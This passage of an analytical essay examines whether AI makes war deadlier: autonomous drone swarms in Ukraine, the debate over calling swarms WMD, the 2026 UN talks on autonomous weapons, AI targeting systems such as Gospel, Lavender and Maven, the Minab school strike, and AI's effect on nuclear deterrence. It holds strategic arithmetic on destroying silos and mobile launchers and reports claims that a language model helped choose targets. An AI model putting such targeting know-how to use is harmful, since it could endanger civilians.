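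*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimates that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones do not reach their target. One of the main reasons is jamming, which cuts the pilot's radio link. Both armies have responded by controlling some drones through a thin fiber-optic cable, which nobody can jam but which limits how far and how freely the drones can fly. Another response is software that locks onto the target and steers the drone over the last stretch without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such software can raise the success rate from between 10 and 20 percent to about 70 or 80 percent.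 If that holds up in general use, autonomy makes a mass attack several times cheaper and also reduces the number of pilots it needs.

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2026 that Ukrainian drones had made 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025. According to Ukraine's breakdown, about 240,000 of these were on soldiers. If Ukraine bought and used all 4.5 million drones it had planned for, it hit one soldier for every 19 drones. At that rate, hitting 100,000 soldiers would take almost 2 million drones, and some of the soldiers would survive. This calculation is rough because many drones target vehicles, some hits came from reusable drones that drop bombs, and Ukraine has an interest in reporting high numbers. Still, the real figure is worse for the attacker than the one in the bottom row of the table.

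It's unclear how this applies to a city. Civilians should be easier to hit than soldiers because they don't have armor, jammers or trenches covered with camouflage nets. UN human rights monitors counted 577 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. Most of them were near the front, where pilots could see what they were hitting.

Long-range drones can reach cities far behind the front, but they are larger and defenders shoot most of them down. On the night of September 7, 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys in what was then its biggest such attack. Ukraine's air force reported shooting down or jamming 747 of them (92 percent), and only a handful of people died. Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones and decoys at Ukraine in 2025, and the UN monitors attributed 682 civilian deaths that year to long-range drones and missiles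 together. Even if drones caused all of those deaths, they killed less than one civilian for every 70 drones and decoys launched.

Russia aims many of these drones at power stations and factories, so a government that only wanted to kill people could kill more per drone. But even if each drone killed ten times as many people, an attacker would need more than 700,000 large drones to kill 100,000 people.

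### How far drones coordinate

Almost none of these attacks involved a swarm in the strict sense. The most advanced demonstrations before the war were also modest, such as the Pentagon's test of 103 unarmed microdrones that made decisions collectively. Viveros Álvarez, in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, credits Israel with the first open use of a swarm in war, in May 2021, when drones located Hamas fighters and relayed their positions for missile strikes from the ground.

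The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. A typical mission involved three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. People chose the target area, and the drones coordinated among themselves when each would strike. The company had tested the software with up to 25 drones. By autumn 2026, operators were increasingly giving tasks to groups of drones instead of flying each one, according to experts cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Manufacturers expected reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but people to keep making the decision to strike.

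Activists say armed drones have attacked independently in some instances, though not widely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). This claim is hard to check because a video of an explosion doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also notes that public information often doesn't establish how much people were involved in a given attack.

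Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases on June 1, 2025 shows how much manpower a major drone attack could still require. Ukrainian agents smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and launched them close to the bases, damaging or destroying bombers that Russia could hardly replace. Zelensky said each drone had its own operator and the preparation took over eighteen months. The raid was still far from an attack in which a few people launch 250,000 drones.

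### Objections and replies

The defenses that make swarms a poor deterrent also weaken the case for calling swarms WMD, because almost any city could acquire some of these defenses. The counterargument is that civilians mostly have none today, and that defenses that stop dozens of drones may fail against thousands. Kallenborn cites a model in which eight drones overwhelmed a US destroyer's defenses and scored about four hits. Jamming considerably reduced the number of hits in the same model, but software that steers drones without a radio link would remove much of that protection. Neither attackers nor defenders are likely to keep the advantage for long, but even an imperfect defense against drones is worth having.

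Logistics are a more serious obstacle for terrorists than for states. A group with no factory would have to buy or steal hundreds of thousands of drones, write the software, test it, and move dozens of containers past customs and police without anyone revealing the plot. The UN human rights office warned before the November 2026 talks that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals. It is plausible that such groups could get ten or a hundred drones, enough to kill a politician or cause carnage at a stadium, but much less plausible that they could carry out an attack on the scale of Hiroshima.

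A state could manage the logistics of a swarm attack, but it usually has simpler ways to kill civilians, such as bombing a city, starving it or cutting off its water. A swarm would appeal mainly to a government that wanted to kill particular kinds of people and leave the buildings intact, or to one that couldn't trust its soldiers to carry out a massacre.

Other critics object to the term WMD itself. A survey of US government usage found 20 different definitions, some with a very low threshold. In 2013 federal prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, a homemade pressure-cooker bomb. These critics would rather name the weapons individually, as in "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear". Kallenborn replies that such a list provides no criterion for adding new weapons. It also oddly groups radiological weapons, which would cause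 far more disruption than death, with nuclear ones.

His reply is fair, but it doesn't set a threshold. He proposes that governments score each swarm based on how many armed drones it has and how large their munitions are. He admits that if a treaty banned swarms of more than 1,000, somebody might build one of 999. An inspector could count drones more easily than verify whether they choose their own targets, because that depends on code the owner can change overnight.

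The strongest objection to Kallenborn's argument is that autonomy might make weapons better at sparing civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine doesn't panic or seek revenge, can combine more sources of information than a soldier, and can hold its fire because it is expendable. Kallenborn answers that calm is of little use without near-human judgment, and that armies won't throw away expensive drones as readily as Arkin supposes. He also quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who in 2012 expected that within the next 50 years machines would have only a limited ability to tell civilians from combatants, and only in narrow circumstances. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and a forecast that long looks shaky, but recognizing a rifle is still much easier than recognizing that the person holding it wants to surrender.

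If Arkin is right, swarms would no longer meet one of the two criteria by which the study classed them as WMD, but they might be no less frightening. The drones in *Slaughterbots* are alarming because they kill only the people their owner has chosen. Software that can reliably tell soldiers from civilians can also be used to hunt civilians, so accuracy makes lawful use easier without making massacres harder. Greater accuracy would therefore weaken Kallenborn's argument more than Russell's.

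### What the label would change

Classifying drone swarms as WMD would change their legal status less than the term suggests. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty would apply, so states could not put armed autonomous swarms in orbit or on the ocean floor. The seabed ban might matter because drones waiting there could threaten missile submarines, as the Modern War Institute article notes. But neither treaty would stop a state from building a swarm or using it on land. Separate treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and no such treaty exists for drones. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep WMD away from terrorists, also covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as written.

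Viveros Álvarez, a Mexican lawyer who sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, accepts that labeling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction would not immediately restrict them, but she hopes the stigma would deter governments and help build support for a ban. She also argues that swarms of thousands would be unlawful anyway, because no operator could follow what so many drones were doing. In her view, they would therefore never pass the legal review that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

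She goes too far in arguing that using any WMD would be a crime against humanity because such weapons cause widespread harm by definition. That crime requires an attack directed against civilians, and a swarm sent to destroy tanks in a desert is not one. Prosecutors also don't need the WMD label when drones attack civilians. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by hunting civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson with ordinary short-range drones flown by human pilots.

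The political effect could be larger. Chemical weapons changed American opinion on intervening in Syria, and governments might respond similarly to a swarm attack if they had already called swarms WMD. The Modern War Institute article suggests that 10,000 drones sent against civilians might justify intervention, while two sent against a military base in an ongoing war probably would not. Most real cases would fall between these two.

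### The UN talks in November 2026

For more than a decade, diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons as conventional weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks focus on human control rather than the number of weapons, so a resulting rule could apply to a single autonomous drone but not to a swarm of 100,000 if people approved every target.

Support for new rules had grown by the time the convention's Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. In 2025, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution that urged the convention's expert group to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The expert group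 adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, its chair told a preparatory meeting at the United Nations. The text left open whether any agreement would be binding. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates also weakened it during drafting by removing a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack.

Campaigners wanted the conference to order one year of negotiations on a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. About 100 countries favored binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

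RBC-Ukraine reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, while China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were willing to support one. The split therefore did not simply follow military power. Ukraine's position is striking because its defense depends so heavily on drones, though a rule that leaves the decision to strike with people would allow most of what its forces now do.

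The convention works by consensus among 128 parties, so any one of them can block a decision. The conference ended early on Saturday, November 21, with an agreement to spend two more years on a possible accord. It is still undecided whether the result will be binding. The text says "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons the laws of war allow states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

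Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. States that wanted to ban landmines negotiated a treaty this way in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

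## 2021 to 2026: software that selects targets and the pace of bombing

AI can make a war deadlier by adding weapons, as a drone swarm would, or by finding targets for existing bombs and missiles faster than human analysts could. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, argues that AI's main military effect is on the tempo of war rather than on explosive power. Software can produce targets around the clock, whereas an army that depends on analysts has to pause because they get tired, change shifts and can look at only a few targets at a time.

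If a shortage of targets limited the destruction in past bombing campaigns, ending that shortage could bring destruction closer to the nuclear scale. Whether it does depends on what other shortages could limit an air force.

### Where software saves time

The US military calls the steps from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. For the first step, analysts used to watch hours of drone video looking for hideouts, and in 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to automate this work. A model can go through the video from many drones at once, which saves analysts a great deal of time. Klare (2026) recounts in *AI Goes to War* that Google dropped out of the project after thousands of its employees protested, and that the data-analysis company Palantir took over.

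Analysts then combine the camera images with other intelligence. Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, merges more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Planners must also check how each candidate target fits the aims of the operation. Preparing a target list used to take hours, but before the 2026 attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

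Software can also help estimate civilian harm. Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms* gives the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. A model of the grid could estimate how long a strike would cut the power and which hospitals and water pumps would stop working, while a hurried planner would have only a vague idea.

Next, lawyers and commanders review the target. Software saves time here mainly by letting people check less. An officer who spends half an hour on each target can approve 16 in an eight-hour shift, while one who spends 20 seconds on each can approve 1,440.

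Targeting software hardly reduces flight time. A Tomahawk cruise missile travels at roughly the speed of an airliner, and some American bombers flew for over 30 hours to hit Iran and return.

The number of targets an air force can hit in a day is therefore the smallest of three numbers: how many it can find, how many it can approve and how many its weapons can reach. Suppose it can find 100, approve 300 and reach 400. Software that finds ten times as many would raise the number of strikes only to 300, because approval would then be the limit. Faster approval would raise it to 400, and any further increase would require more aircraft or missiles.

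### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military uses a system named Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and used it in the eleven-day war with Hamas in May 2021. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the military at the time, later told the Israeli news site Ynet that the military had previously produced 50 targets in Gaza a year and that the new system produced 100 a day, which is about 700 times the earlier rate.

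The number of strikes rose much less. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Israel's military said it struck 15,000 targets in Gaza in 35 days, or about 430 a day. In its 2014 war there, it struck 5,000 to 6,000 targets in 51 days, or about 110 a day. The comparison with Kochavi's figures is rough, because 50 a year was a peacetime rate and Israel wanted a much heavier campaign in 2023. But the fourfold increase in strikes suggests that finding targets had not been the only limit on the pace of bombing.

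Lavender, the other well-known Israeli system, marks people. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, described it in April 2024 based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said it scored Gaza residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described himself as a rubber stamp. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which summarizes the report, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often checking only that the target was male.

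The officers also said they knew that about 10 percent of the names were wrong. On a list of 37,000, that would be 3,700 people, or about one in 600 of Gaza's residents. A system can be right about nearly everyone it scores and still produce thousands of wrong names, because civilians far outnumber militants. Its operators can also get more targets by lowering the score that counts as suspicious, though each name they add is less likely to be right. Unlike a list of a country's missile bases, a list of suspects can grow until it includes most of the men in a city.

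Israel's military denied much of this, telling *The Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful. In both accounts, software combines intelligence about people and an officer approves the attack, but the accounts differ on how much the officer checks. Outsiders cannot settle this without the military's records, though the officers' account is hard to dismiss because six of them describe the same practice.

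### Maven and the bombing of Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The US military published running totals of the targets its own forces had struck.

| Date in 2026 | Targets struck since February 28 | Average per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| About March 11 | over 5,500 | about 450 |
| March 18 | over 7,800 | about 330 |
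| March 25 | over 10,000 | about 310 |
| March 28 | over 11,000 | about 330 |
| April 8 | over 13,000 | about 200 |

The totals for March come from US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, as reported by Defence Industry Europe, Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026), Israel National News' *CENTCOM chief* and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Says Over 11,000 Targets Struck in Iran* (2026). General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, gave the last total at a briefing that The Free Press Journal's *US Hits Over 13,000 Targets, 13 American Troops Killed In Iran War* reported. The average was about 340 targets a day over the whole campaign, which Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said took less than 40 days. The pace was lower still after the strikes resumed in July, with Central Command reporting about 140 targets on July 12.

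Officials have confirmed that AI played a part in this. In March, Cooper said that "advanced AI tools" had cut tasks that took hours or even days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any system. By May, the Pentagon's AI chief was saying that use of Maven had surged for the strikes, according to an article that Human Rights Watch cites.

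Other claims rest on press reports, including the claim that Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model, together identified priority targets and helped choose the munitions. Outsiders cannot tell from any of this how many of the 13,000 targets came from software and how many from lists that analysts had built up over years. Caine said that over 4,000 were "dynamic" targets, which turned up during the fighting. Speed matters most for these because a missile launcher, unlike a shipyard, may drive away within minutes.

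### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By that evening, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies, and state media later reported 168 dead (Associated Press, 2026). After months of checking names, Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168 (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). The town's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, so the counts are unusually close for a wartime attack.

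The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, according to Bloomberg's investigation, new walls and entrances separated it from the base, and a satellite picture from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls. A US analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the school remained classified as a military facility. Planners entered it into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

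Accounts differ on AI's role. Officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg anonymously that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times reported that former military officials also blamed the people who had supplied the old data.

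The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates a different failure, described by CNN's sources. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but officers ignored them for "expediency". If that platform was Maven, it's hard to see why staff would have assumed that no warning meant the data were current. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program, or if the people who saw them were not the ones who relied on Maven.

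There is good evidence that the target data were out of date, but no public evidence that an AI model misclassified an image of the school as a barracks. Outdated data can cause this kind of error without AI. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its planners had the wrong location for their intended target and their databases didn't show the embassy's new address.

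AI more plausibly contributed through speed, because preparing a target list in minutes leaves less time for someone to look at a recent photograph. But the hurry was also a political choice. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut most of the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the school. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

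UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes at Minab and in another strike that day. They wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold back their own report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

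At this pace, even a low error rate leads to many mistaken strikes. If one target in a thousand is a school or clinic that the database lists as military, a campaign of 13,000 targets will hit 13 of them. An air force that triples its number of strikes has to cut its error rate by two-thirds to keep the number of mistakes the same, and rushing tends to raise that rate. Software might help catch errors. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

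### What limits the destruction

Aircraft and crews seem to have limited the pace of US bombing once targets were plentiful. By March 18, Central Command had counted about 8,000 combat flights and 7,800 targets. A week later it had counted over 10,000 of each, and by March 28 over 11,000 of each. If the software had set the pace, the number of targets should have risen above the number of flights as staff got used to it. The comparison is only suggestive, because ships also fired missiles and some combat flights drop nothing.

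Watson writes that the lethality of traditional forces grows roughly with their stock of weapons, while AI's lethality grows nonlinearly with speed and connectivity. The flight counts give little support to her claim about AI. She also concedes that the stock of weapons still matters, and it seems to have mattered a great deal in Iran.

Munitions are another limit. A Tomahawk costs roughly $2 million, so hitting 13,000 targets with one each would cost $26 billion, and factories could not replace them for many years. An air force can hit that many targets only by dropping cheaper bombs from aircraft, which first have to get past the enemy's air defenses. Caine said US forces had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defenses, but they could not count on doing that to Russia or China. Israel also ran into a shortage of munitions, according to *+972*, whose sources said the military used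 cheap unguided bombs against junior militants to save its guided ones. The unguided bombs can bring down a whole building on everyone inside. In that case, a longer target list led to less careful bombing because there weren't enough guided bombs for everyone on it.

An air force can also run out of targets worth hitting. The pace of bombing in Iran fell by more than half after the first day, perhaps because planners had used up the fixed targets they had spent years identifying. But tired crews or a wish to save munitions would also have slowed the bombing, and the totals don't show which explanation is right.

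Human review is the easiest of these limits to remove. Building aircraft takes years, but a government can shorten the checks with one order. Two days after Minab, Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement" (The Intercept, 2026). Human Rights Watch argues that the laws of war do not allow this, because an attacker that creates its own time pressure can't use it to excuse skipping precautions. This seems right, but the law restrains only governments that care about it or fear being held to it.

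### Bombs and deaths per day

The 1991 air campaign against Iraq is a good comparison because it was large and used no AI of this kind. American aircraft dropped about 80,000 metric tons of bombs in 43 days. The coalition carried out about 42,000 strikes, or nearly 1,000 a day. The United States hit about that many targets on its first day in Iran. But a strike in 1991 meant one aircraft attacking one target, and several aircraft often attacked the same target, so the coalition destroyed far fewer than 1,000 targets a day. Guided bombs account for much of the improvement since then, and most of them need no AI.

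The weight of the bombs dropped on Iran has to be estimated. The table's estimate is based on one or two 2,000-pound bombs per target, which is probably too high, since a Tomahawk's warhead weighs about half as much.

| Attack | Bombs per day (metric tons) | Deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | one bomb of 4.4 | about 70,000 at first |
| Tokyo, March 9–10, 1945 | about 1,500 | about 100,000 |
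| Iraq, 1991 | about 1,900 | about 50 civilians; soldiers not included |
| Gaza, 2023 | about 670 in the first six days | about 320 in the first five weeks |
| Iran, 2026 (US bombs only) | about 300 to 600 | at least 10 children; adults not included |

Iraq's government counted about 2,300 civilian deaths in 1991. Israel's air force said it had dropped 4,000 tons of bombs on Gaza in six days, and Gaza's health ministry had counted about 11,000 dead by November 10.

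The available death counts for Iran cover children. According to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*, Al Jazeera reported that at least 383 children and adolescents had been killed in the campaign that began on February 28, while an Iranian vice president gave a total of 623. The higher figure may include deaths from the war of June 2025, and both counts include victims of Israeli strikes. Even if all 623 died in the campaign's first 40 days, and ten adults died for every child, the toll would be under 180 a day.

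None of the three recent campaigns came close to the two attacks of 1945. Iran and Gaza received fewer tons of bombs a day than Iraq did in 1991. Many more people died each day in Gaza than the counted civilian deaths per day in Iraq, mostly because Israel was bombing a crowded strip of land. Israel's bombing killed less than one person per target on average. At that ratio and pace, killing 100,000 people would take about ten months.

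The result is similar for explosive energy. A little under half the weight of a 2,000-pound bomb is explosive, so 26,000 of them contain about 11,000 tons of explosive. So even on the generous assumption, the United States released less energy over Iran in more than five weeks than the Hiroshima bomb did. The most common US nuclear warhead today would release about eight times as much energy as the whole campaign.

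This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because many small explosions damage more ground than one large explosion with the same total yield. Gaza shows what a long bombing campaign can do. By October 2025, UN satellite analysts estimated that about four-fifths of the buildings there had been damaged, and the health ministry's count of the dead passed 70,000 the following month. That is about as many people as died initially in Hiroshima, although artillery, ground combat and demolition crews caused some of the deaths and damage in Gaza. The destruction took more than two years, and Israel's government could have stopped at any time. AI matters most here if it makes a long campaign easier to sustain by ensuring that the military does not run out of targets.

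### Nuclear war or nuclear winter

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation argued in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024) that AI is less like a nuclear blast than like nuclear winter, the collapse of harvests that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. They think AI does harm through uncertain, complicated chains of effects, such as disinformation that breeds distrust and social media algorithms that polarize people. They also warn that treating AI as a sudden catastrophe could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

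They were responding to a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That statement was about how seriously to take the risk and made no claim about how fast the harm would come, so their objection is a little unfair.

Part of their argument also applies to bombing, although none of their examples involve it. The harm from faster targeting builds up one strike at a time, and much of it comes later. Geairon observes that in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan the worst effects of attacks on infrastructure came from long disruptions, as when a power cut stops the water supply and then the hospitals. Counts of people killed by bombs leave out most of this harm.

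The analogy with nuclear winter fits badly in other ways. Nuclear winter would happen quickly, destroying civilization within "months or years" according to the Wall Street Journal's *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025). Unlike a bombing campaign, it would continue after the fighting stopped, because nobody could remove the soot from the atmosphere. A bombing also has a much shorter chain of causes. At Minab the chain ran from an outdated database entry to a target list to two missiles, and investigators could trace most of it within months. Harm that people can trace and interrupt is easier to prevent than either kind of nuclear catastrophe, provided that someone is willing to slow the bombing.

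## 2017 to 2026: whether AI could upset nuclear deterrence

Finding targets faster would matter most if the targets were nuclear weapons. An air force that misses a truck carrying a conventional missile can try again the next day, but an attacker that misses one carrying a nuclear missile may lose a city. A strike meant to disarm a nuclear rival therefore has to destroy almost all of its nuclear weapons at once. For decades most strategists thought this was impossible against a large arsenal. Since 2017 they have argued about whether better sensors and AI are changing that, and about what leaders might do if they believed it.

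### Silos and accuracy

The argument that disarming strikes are getting easier comes mainly from *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. Press also worked on the *Atomic Aversion* experiment. They point out that a state can protect its nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding them or owning a great many. They argue that weapons are now accurate enough to destroy the silos, that sensors are making it harder to hide weapons, and that arsenals have been cut since the Cold War.

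*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center research summary, reports that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. At 9 percent, an attacker would need about 25 warheads to have a 90 percent chance of destroying one silo. It could hardly use that many, because the explosion of one warhead tends to destroy or deflect the next, a problem called fratricide.

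Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains why accuracy removes this problem. An accurate warhead either destroys the silo or breaks down in flight and never explodes there, so a second can safely follow. If each warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo, firing one at each of 200 silos would leave 20 standing on average. Firing two at each would leave an average of two, and firing three would most likely leave none. Accuracy also lets the attacker use smaller warheads that explode too high to cause much fallout. The attack would then kill fewer civilians, which might make a leader more willing to order it.

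None of this requires AI, because the enemy already knows where the silos are. AI matters much more for the weapons that move.

### Finding launchers and submarines

A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries a missile and can hide in a tunnel, a garage or a forest. To destroy it, an attacker must first record it with a satellite, drone or ground sensor, then pick it out from millions of ordinary vehicles. As with Maven, software can speed up this search and combine several kinds of evidence, a step called data fusion. For example, a blurred radar image, a brief radio signal and a fuel truck on a forest road can together reveal a hidden launcher, even if each means little alone.

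The attacker must then follow the launcher or predict where it will be when a weapon arrives. The search area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. At 40 kilometers an hour, a launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometers after half an hour. If the launcher is about as fragile as the wooden houses of Hiroshima, a 90-kiloton warhead would wreck it anywhere within about 41 square kilometers, so covering the circle would take at least 30 warheads. After ten minutes, four might be enough. Software that ruled out nine-tenths of the larger circle, because those areas have no roads or only weak bridges, would reduce the number of warheads needed by a similar amount.

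Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most light. An article for the Modern War Institute on superintelligence and nuclear deterrence lists faint traces that a very advanced AI might pick out, such as tiny temperature changes and the swirls a hull leaves behind. But software can separate a weak signal from noise only if a sensor has recorded it, and the ocean is very large. Ten hours after a sighting, a submarine moving at 9 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in about 25,000 square kilometers, so a single detection is nearly useless unless something follows the submarine. Chinese analysts have suggested that swarms of underwater drones could do this at the straits that US missile submarines pass through.

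Lieber and Press have better evidence about the past, and about small countries, than about today's great powers. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Ludvik objects that secrecy hides how vulnerable modern submarines are, so the Soviet case shows only what was once possible. Lieber and Press also mapped how well sensors could watch North Korea's roads for mobile launchers. Ludvik points to a footnote in which they admit that this result doesn't apply directly to Russia or China.

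Evidence from war is also limited. In 1991 the coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. American sensors are much better now, but the count of over 4,000 "dynamic" targets struck in Iran in 2026 doesn't show how many launchers escaped.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has the same independent chance, *p*, of destroying each one. On average, 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

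| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 | 0.003 percent |
| 95 percent | 5 | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 1 | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |

A 95 percent success rate, though excellent in any other kind of war, would leave an average of five out of 100 nuclear launchers intact, and any of them might kill a million people. Even at 99 percent, the attacker would be more likely than not to suffer retaliation.

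The percentages are also harder to reach than they look, because each one covers several steps. If finding a launcher, tracking it, getting the weapon to work and hitting the target each have a 99 percent chance of success, the attacker has about a 96 percent chance of destroying that launcher and about a 2 percent chance of destroying all 100. More warheads can make up for those that fail or miss, but warheads aimed at known positions won't destroy a launcher that nobody has found. Better detection could therefore help an attacker more than further gains in accuracy would.

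Missile defense could make up part of the shortfall. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defense has an 80 percent chance of stopping each, a strike that destroys 95 percent of the launchers has a 37 percent chance of letting nothing through, compared with 0.6 percent without the defense. AI might help by assigning interceptors faster and by comparing data from several sensors to tell warheads from decoys. But AI could not tell them apart if they looked the same to every sensor, and a light balloon in space can follow the same path as a heavy warhead. No existing defense comes close to 80 percent against Russian or Chinese missiles. Still, a defense that would fail against 100 missiles might cope with five, which helps explain why Russia and China worry about American defenses that could not stop a full attack.

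An attacker's chance of destroying every launcher depends heavily on the size of the arsenal. Against ten launchers, a 95 percent success rate per launcher gives a 60 percent chance that none survives, and a 99 percent rate gives a 90 percent chance. Lieber and Press therefore think that arms reductions have become dangerous. At 99 percent, cutting 100 launchers to 50 would raise the attacker's chance of complete success from 37 to 61 percent. A state could protect itself by building more launchers. Going from 100 to 200 would lower the attacker's chance to 13 percent. Ludvik expects great powers to keep enough survivable weapons if they are willing to pay for them, but thinks smaller nuclear states may be unable to keep up.

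### Decoys and doubts

An attacker would also have to be confident in its estimate of success. Suppose its method has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, but there is a one in five chance that the enemy has learned to fool it, which would lower the rate to 90 percent. The attacker would then have about a 72 percent chance of complete success and a 20 percent chance of facing around ten surviving launchers. The defender only has to keep the attacker in doubt about whether the method will work, even if it can't be certain of defeating it.

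AI can help create this doubt. The Modern War Institute article describes fake images slipped into satellite feeds and underwater drones that imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine. Russia and Ukraine already use large numbers of simpler decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors. According to the article, any lead in hiding or finding weapons is likely to be short-lived and hard to measure. That could make leaders less willing to strike first, but it could also push them into arms races and more aggressive spying.

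Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, were more worried. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), they reported on workshops where experts discussed AI and nuclear security up to 2040. Geist and Lohn concluded that even modest improvements in AI could make nuclear deterrence less stable by then, partly because of what rivals might believe AI could do. AI has improved far more than that since 2018, but most dramatically in language and programming, and it's unclear how much this progress helps with finding submarines.

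In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that even very capable AI would soon free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. This seems right for the largest arsenals. A government could test its software on exercises and old data, but it could never rehearse the whole attack against the real enemy, so the first full test would be the war. A country whose AI gave it a decisive advantage in everything else would still face this problem.

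### Why a leader might act early

The risk of missing some launchers can deter an attacker without reassuring the target's leader, who has to worry that the attacker might have kept a breakthrough secret. The leader also can't be sure that the attacker would consider five surviving missiles unacceptable, especially if the attacker trusts its own missile defense.

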